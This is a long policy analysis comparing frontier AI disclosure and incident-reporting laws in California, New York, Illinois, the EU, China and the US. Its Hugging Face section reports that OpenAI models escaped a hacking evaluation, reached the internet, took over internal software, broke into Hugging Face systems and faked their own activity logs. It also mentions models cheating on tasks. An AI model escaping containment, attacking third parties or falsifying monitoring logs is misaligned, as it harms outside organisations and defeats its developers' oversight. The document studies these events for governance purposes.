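The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A start-up that trains an equally powerful model with investors' money has to publish only basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports, and not a risk assessment. It must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The exemption spares small companies some work, although a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue.

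"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. On a literal reading, the definition excludes an attack on a power station in which a gang closely directs the model.

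A large developer has three regular documents to produce:

| Document | When | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Reviewed at least once a year | Public | How the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages risks from internal use |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | Basic facts, plus summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
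| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |

The transparency report can be part of a system card, so companies that already publish detailed cards have little to add. The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or what result should stop a launch.

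A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to tell readers what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### The confidential summaries of internal use

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company can use a new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. The confidential summaries could be very useful for safety because they cover this period, when the EU's Model Report and the federal review may still be months away.

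The requirement is rather thin, though, because a company has to summarise "any assessment" it makes of the risk, and the summary of a superficial assessment will be superficial too. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what specific information developers should disclose. They propose covering the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards, and the company's governance. When describing how it uses the model, for example, a company might disclose that the model can edit the software that monitors it, which a general statement about low risk would leave out.

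The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it gets from developers, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require it to review the summaries of internal use. The law also doesn't let the office halt a model's internal use. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly report that the office must send the legislature from 2027 covers only incidents, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone read a summary or acted on it.

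### Why companies must keep their own rules

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just large enough to qualify, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a company 3 percent or more.

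Because companies must follow rules they wrote themselves, legislators didn't have to guess which tests would make sense in two years' time, and it is harder for a company to complain that the rules are unworkable. This follows the approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify" in their report for the governor.

The drawback is that a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to install a named safeguard before launch. A company can also relax one of its own rules and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. The wording of the law would allow it to launch a model before publishing the change.

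Before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. The question came up in the law's first six weeks.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework called for special safeguards for such models in case they deceived their developer, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by launching the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

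OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

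Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted OpenAI's judgement of the model's autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

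OpenAI had therefore interpreted its own rule and then decided, on evidence it admitted was indirect, that its model didn't meet the condition. This doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI may have had autonomy in mind when it wrote the framework, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But outsiders can't use a rule to check a company's conduct if only the company knows what the rule means.

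An honest misreading might not be a defence. SB 53's exception for statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith doesn't cover failing to follow a framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI described its compliance honestly but still broke its own rule.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to announce when it examines and rejects a complaint, so the first public test of the law could end without the public learning what the disputed rule required.

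### Separate documents for the law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond the law.

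OpenAI's new framework has fairly concrete tiers for cyberattacks and weapons. Its highest cyber tier, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But OpenAI describes most of the tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". OpenAI also promises to fit safeguards to a model's capabilities only "as appropriate", and the section on safeguards doesn't tie specific safeguards to specific tiers. If OpenAI launched a model like GPT-5.3-Codex today, critics would probably find it harder to identify a specific broken promise in the document that California enforces.

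Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Anthropic had moved commitments on security audits from the policy into the framework without making the connection clear in its account of the changes. The move may have made these commitments easier to enforce, but a reader of the policy alone would think that Anthropic had dropped them. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them.

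### What changed in the first year

Zhu's study provides the most detailed evidence on how companies have revised their frameworks. It traces 710 commitments by seven developers across twelve revisions, some of which predate SB 53. Of the changes that affected the substance of an existing commitment, 75 percent weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half.

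Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions. A reader relying only on those accounts could not have identified 64 percent of the substantive changes. The companies mentioned the general subject of about half of these unidentifiable changes and did not mention the rest. They were also less open about weakening a commitment (70 percent of changes unidentifiable) than about strengthening one (52 percent).

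An earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an illustration. The next version referred only to "historical rates", which is harder to measure, while the announcement described DeepMind's capability levels as "sharpened".

SB 53 has not visibly improved this. The share of changes left unidentified was 60 percent for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for those completed after, though eight revisions are far too few to show what the law caused. The law requires companies to justify each material modification, but they can justify a new policy in general terms without listing what they changed. Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would also work. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but didn't for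 its largest, which had 86 substantive changes.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions in the study. The last, between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 substantive changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. If the revised document is xAI's framework under SB 53 and xAI made the changes after the law took effect, it should have published a justification. But Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and xAI may use a different document to comply, as OpenAI does.

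The figures warrant caution because language models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The study also compares what companies wrote, not what they did.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is somewhat more positive. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The index still describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Neither study counts how many developers obeyed SB 53 in its first year, which would require the confidential summaries as well as the public documents.

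In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to implementing SB 53. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) call the law a "critical first step" whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. They consider several basic choices still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. They also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

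One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and one of the guide's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with developers for such experts.

### What New York and Illinois add

The two newer laws use the same thresholds and cover the same risks as California's, according to a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They differ in these ways:

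| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Framework | Ten required subjects | More detail than in California | Similar to California |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

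New York and Illinois also give companies much less time to report serious incidents. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the extra detail New York requires in frameworks could matter more than the shorter deadlines, if it makes companies state when a safeguard applies. A company will probably write one framework that satisfies the strictest state, in which case Californians would benefit from New York's rule too.

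Because New York chose a financial regulator, it could send confidential safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. States with few AI specialists could then learn from one another's reports.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before it passed the legislature. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which would be a very small sum for a company of that size.

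### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must know frontier AI safety, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same pay whatever the findings. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and make no copies.

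The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, explains any material departures, recommends corrections and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask to see the full version. Under the White House Accord, the auditor's findings go only to a committee of the company's own board.

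METR stresses that this audit covers procedure, not safety. For example, a company might promise in its framework to test every model's knowledge of biological weapons with a 50-question quiz. The auditor can confirm that the company gave the quiz, recorded the score and followed its own rule about what to do next. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the quiz was adequate, so the company could pass the audit with a model that helps people make such weapons.

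A procedural audit can still be valuable. An auditor of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards, and would have seen internal records that the Midas Project could not. The audit also addresses a weakness in California's law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions.

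Supporters compare the new auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a client's accounts. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also shows that this risk doesn't always keep an auditor honest. Accountants also have detailed standards to follow, while the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary federal one.

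States are starting to set rules for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition reports that California lawmakers enacted two measures in 2026, one to develop standards for AI auditors and one to bar unregistered people from conducting AI audits. Virginia ordered a study on licensing auditors. Just over a year remains to train auditors and agree on methods before the Illinois requirement begins.

### Protection for employees who report risks

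SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who may know about a broken rule long before an auditor does. It forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

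Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the company's response. The company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

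The main gap is that SB 53's special protection doesn't cover employees outside the safety team. California's general whistleblower law does protect any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency. But an engineer outside the safety team may notice a danger that breaks no law, such as a weak safeguard that the company never promised to strengthen. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this gap to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

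Illinois forbids retaliation against employees who disclose any violation of SB 315 in good faith, and it doesn't limit whom they may tell. METR thinks this may protect someone who goes to the press. California's special protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

Employees in Europe can report through the AI Office's online channel, and EU law protects employees whose contracts fall under it. An employee in San Francisco can use the same channel, but SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports includes no foreign authority. Employers that have signed the Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the competent authorities. An American employee may find that promise harder to enforce than a state law.

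### Burden and patchwork

Some critics think these laws already demand too much. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies and warned of "mountains of paperwork". Writing frameworks, reports and summaries and, from 2028, paying an auditor is a real burden. But the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of the documents resemble ones that leading developers already produced. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it lets developers choose their own safety measures and spares smaller companies unnecessary work.

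The free-market side is also divided. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's governor, who signed SB 53, said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

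The other common objection is that companies will face different laws in different states. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that this is costly and confusing, and wants a federal law that replaces the state ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft that combined similar disclosure duties with a three-year restriction on state laws. The main bills now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

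So far the laws are fairly compatible. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as apparently coordinated, with Illinois adding audits to the shared definitions and duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for Congress to build on that consensus. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from adding local rules for frontier developers.

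The patchwork objection is stronger for enforcement. A company can send the same framework to three states, but officials in each will have to decide what its promises mean. If the framework is as ambiguous as the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, California could accept the company's reading while New York fines it for the same launch. Companies write these frameworks, so they can reduce that risk by making them clearer.

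## What had to be reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

California's disclosure law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was the first big test of AI incident reporting rules, and no American rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. One was a research prototype it never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had launched to the public on July 9, 2026. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The models, running as many agents, got online anyway and searched for the test answers. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised part of Hugging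 Face's production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who told whom

Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face had detected and stopped it and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know which model was responsible.

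OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on July 19, according to its later technical report. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. The public already knew about the attack from Hugging Face, and learned from OpenAI that its models had carried it out.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented". It didn't say what data the agents had reached or how long they had access, and the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, the executive director of CSET, was among those who called on OpenAI to share far more. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's own update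 that day was seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's full technical report came in late August, and it revealed that staff had seen warning signs well before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
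- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. They shut it down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. Because this disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could limit what they examined. Their report covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI was much more open about its models' behaviour than about its managers' decisions.

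### California's definition

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law in AGORA lists four kinds:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without permission, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
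- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

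Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. In July, two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), analyzed that kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every element uncertain.

On deception, they noted that the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Then in August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor models, so faking them looks very much like deceiving the developer.

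KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exemption for tests as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive it and attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better.

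The last element is the hardest to assess. Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited financial damage showed a materially higher risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. But OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that abilities seen in tests carry over to real-world settings. An unreleased model that evades its developer and hacks a third party is some evidence about catastrophic risk, but whether that evidence is "material" is a matter of judgement.

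The state decided the law didn't apply. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke before METR's findings on the faked logs came out, and the office has not publicly explained how it interpreted each element of the law.

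A report to the state would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public couldn't have requested a copy, and the office's yearly report on incidents will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes, so Hugging Face could have used it. But Cal OES doesn't have to review these reports, and on July 16 Hugging Face couldn't have named the developer.

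### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. Neither law was in force in July. Both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so developers won't have to report an incident that falls outside California's definition under either law.

The deadline could have mattered if the law's definition had been broad enough to cover the takeover of internal software that OpenAI's staff found on July 5. A report due in 72 hours would have reached officials by July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, while a report due in 15 days could have arrived on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. State officials might have done nothing with three days' warning, but the present rules didn't require OpenAI to give them any.

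### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
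| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The break-in fits the second row best. Unlike the American laws, the Code doesn't require an injury or proof of deception for this category. It also calls for much more information than they do, including an analysis of the root cause and any connected pattern, such as near misses. An honest report would therefore have had to address the warnings of June 27 and July 5. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

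Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. But only one of the two models was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been on general sale for two days when agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which weakens the argument that the whole incident fell outside the Act. OpenAI could respond that the prototype did most of the damage and that the version of Sol in the test lacked the released version's safeguards. The Code's commitment to report incidents during development would still apply to both models.

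In any case, the AI Office couldn't fine anyone until August 2. Whether OpenAI sent it an incident report in July is not public.

### China

China has no special rule for AI models that escape a test, but it has strict general rules on cybersecurity incidents. Under measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in September 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report an incident that is "relatively major" or worse within one hour. Most other network operators must report to the CAC's office in their province within four hours. Operators must also file a full report within 30 days of resolving the incident.

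Under these rules, whether an incident must be reported depends on the damage to networks and data, whatever caused it. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). If a Chinese developer's model had broken into a Chinese platform in the same way, the platform would have had to report it only if the damage reached that level. The developer might also have had to report the damage to its own network. Officials would not necessarily have learned much about the model from either report.

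The generative AI filing adds almost no reporting duties in a case like this. The Interim Measures require a provider to report illegal content that its service produces and users who break the law with the service. They don't apply to a model that a company hasn't offered to the public. China has the shortest reporting deadline of the three jurisdictions, but a developer whose model escaped without causing much damage might have nothing to report there.

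### The federal government

No federal AI rule required OpenAI to report the break-in to the US government. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure provides for reports within 72 hours, but from the organisation attacked, not the one whose software carries out the attack. The White House completed its voluntary framework for frontier models only in August.

KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The contents and dates of those communications are not public.

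The table applies each rule to July 20, when OpenAI concluded that its models were probably behind the attack.

| Rule | Time allowed | Date due | Did OpenAI have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | August 4 | No, according to the state, but the wording leaves room for doubt |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | July 23 | No, because neither was in force. The same doubt about the definition would have arisen |
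| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 25 | Probably, as a signatory. Lawyers dispute whether the Act itself covers models in testing |
| China's cybersecurity rules | 4 hours for most operators | July 20 | No, because it didn't happen in China. A similar case there would depend on the damage |
| US federal rules | None | None | No |

The gaps in reporting were the earlier warnings, which no American rule covered, and the details of the break-in, which OpenAI released when it chose to. Slow reporting after the discovery was not the main problem, since OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on July 21, before any of the Western deadlines.

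Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much an incident would teach the government or the public, instead of on proof of deception or harm. Officials often need the report to find out whether a model deceived anyone, so it makes little sense to require proof first. This standard could produce too many reports to read. METR had found months earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a small state office can't read a separate report on every attempt. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, and a brief notice followed by a fuller account for urgent ones. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, since nobody can list all the right questions in advance.

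### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Mission Local reports that these cases didn't trigger SB 53's reporting requirement either.

On July 20, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

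In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly admitted to losing containment of a model, and it warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had nothing to report. Meta soon disclosed an incident of its own. When reporting is voluntary, companies that admit to incidents face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A count of known incidents is therefore a better guide to which companies disclose them than to whose models are safest.

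### Investigations by state attorneys general

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. It also wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, a sign of how little some officials knew. None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law like California's.

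California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him when it restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The agreement gives Bonta unusual leverage, and its security commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

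Investigators can demand internal documents, which METR and Redwood had agreed to work without on the most sensitive questions. Investigators could find out what OpenAI's managers knew in June. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents: conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

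OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suspected that OpenAI might also gain a "moat" against competitors. He argued in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra staff, technology and paperwork would slow down younger companies. OpenAI had made much the same argument about compliance costs when it opposed state rules in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

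The suspicion is weaker for start-ups, because SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and Kimura's argument depends largely on lawmakers extending the new duties to them. The companies most likely to pay for compliance are Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which can afford it.

OpenAI has a more plausible commercial motive. By August it was spending heavily on tighter controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would make its main rivals bear similar costs, which would help OpenAI but is also a respectable argument for regulation. Kimura himself acknowledged that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

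The request also improved OpenAI's image while prosecutors were asking questions. The request defines a serious incident narrowly. The definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the takeover of OpenAI's own software on July 5, because that involved no third party. A law that used OpenAI's wording could miss the kind of early warning that officials would have found most useful.

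### Wiener's view and the next bills

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but that there was more work to do. He later told Mission Local that the hack would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He has a good case, because SB 1047 required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, even without injury or deception. But the incident still had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether that bill applied, too.

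Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". At another hearing in October, she promised a comprehensive package of bills once the legislature returned, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues also say California still needs, among other things, better information on serious incidents.

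No amendment to the incident rules is known to have passed. Newsom, who leaves office in January, has acted by executive order instead. In September he told state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In early December he was planning another order to help agencies put new AI safety laws into effect quickly, though the legislature had not yet passed those laws (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*).

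## Which disclosures serve safety, state control or market legitimacy

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 x 10^26 operations. In March 2027 it launches the model as a public chatbot in China, the EU and the United States. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, and it takes part in the voluntary federal review. (Assume too that Beijing admits the chatbot and Washington lets it leave.)

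The training used three times the computation at which California's SB 53 starts to apply, and thirty times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The company's revenue is four times the level that makes it a "large frontier developer" in California. China's rules have no such thresholds. Pi and colleagues point out that they apply because the public can use the chatbot, wherever the company built it.

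### One chatbot in three markets

| Disclosure | Who gets it | When | Who checks it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm registration | CAC, with a short entry for the public | Within ten working days of launch, though app stores want the number first | CAC, mostly for completeness | A fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or a halt to updates |
| China: generative AI filing | CAC | Before launch | Officials or their contractors, who question the model | The launch waits until the answers satisfy them |
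| EU: notice of training above 10^25 operations | Commission | Within two weeks | Commission | The duties for systemic risk, unless the Commission grants an exemption |
| EU: technical documentation | AI Office on request, with a shorter version for firms that build on the model | Ready by launch | AI Office, if it asks | A fine |
| EU: training-content summary | Public | By launch | AI Office, for form only | A fine |
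| EU: Framework and Model Report | AI Office | Framework before launch, report by launch | AI Office and outside evaluators | A fine, a restriction or a recall |
| US: access to the model | Federal officials | Up to 30 days before release | Officials, with their own tests | Nothing by rule, though officials have asked for a delay and used export controls |
| US: auditor's report under the Accord | Committee of the company's board | No date | An auditor the company hires | The board can order repairs or a delay |
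| California: frontier AI framework | Public | Already online, with a yearly review | Any reader, and the Attorney General | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Public | By launch | Any reader, and the Attorney General | The same penalty |
| California: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Nobody has to | The same penalty for not sending it |
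| California: training-data documentation | Public | Before release | Nobody in particular | The law names no enforcer |

New York's RAISE Act adds a more detailed framework, and repeat violations there can cost up to $3 million, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The EU could fine this company up to 3 percent of its revenue, or $60 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Freshfields, or 0.05 percent of the company's revenue. China's largest registry fine is about $14,000, but if the company earned a tenth of its revenue there, each month that a delay kept it offline would cost it about $17 million.

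No recipient sees everything. China's CAC gets the list of blocked keywords, but the company doesn't have to tell it whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The EU's AI Office gets the results of tests for that risk but has no routine chance to question the chatbot before launch. Californians get a summary of the results. US federal officials can run their own hacking tests but may never learn what the company told the AI Office.

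### If the company changes how it uses the model

Each column below changes one fact and leaves the rest alone.

| Disclosure | Company uses the model only internally | Company also publishes the weights | Company sells only to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm registration | Goes | Stays | Stays, as a "technical supporter" |
| China: generative AI filing | Goes | Stays for the chatbot | Usually goes |
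| EU: all four disclosures | Go, unless the use is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights | Stay | Stay |
| US: access to the model | Goes | Goes | Apparently stays |
| US: auditor's report | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| California: framework | Stays | Stays | Stays |
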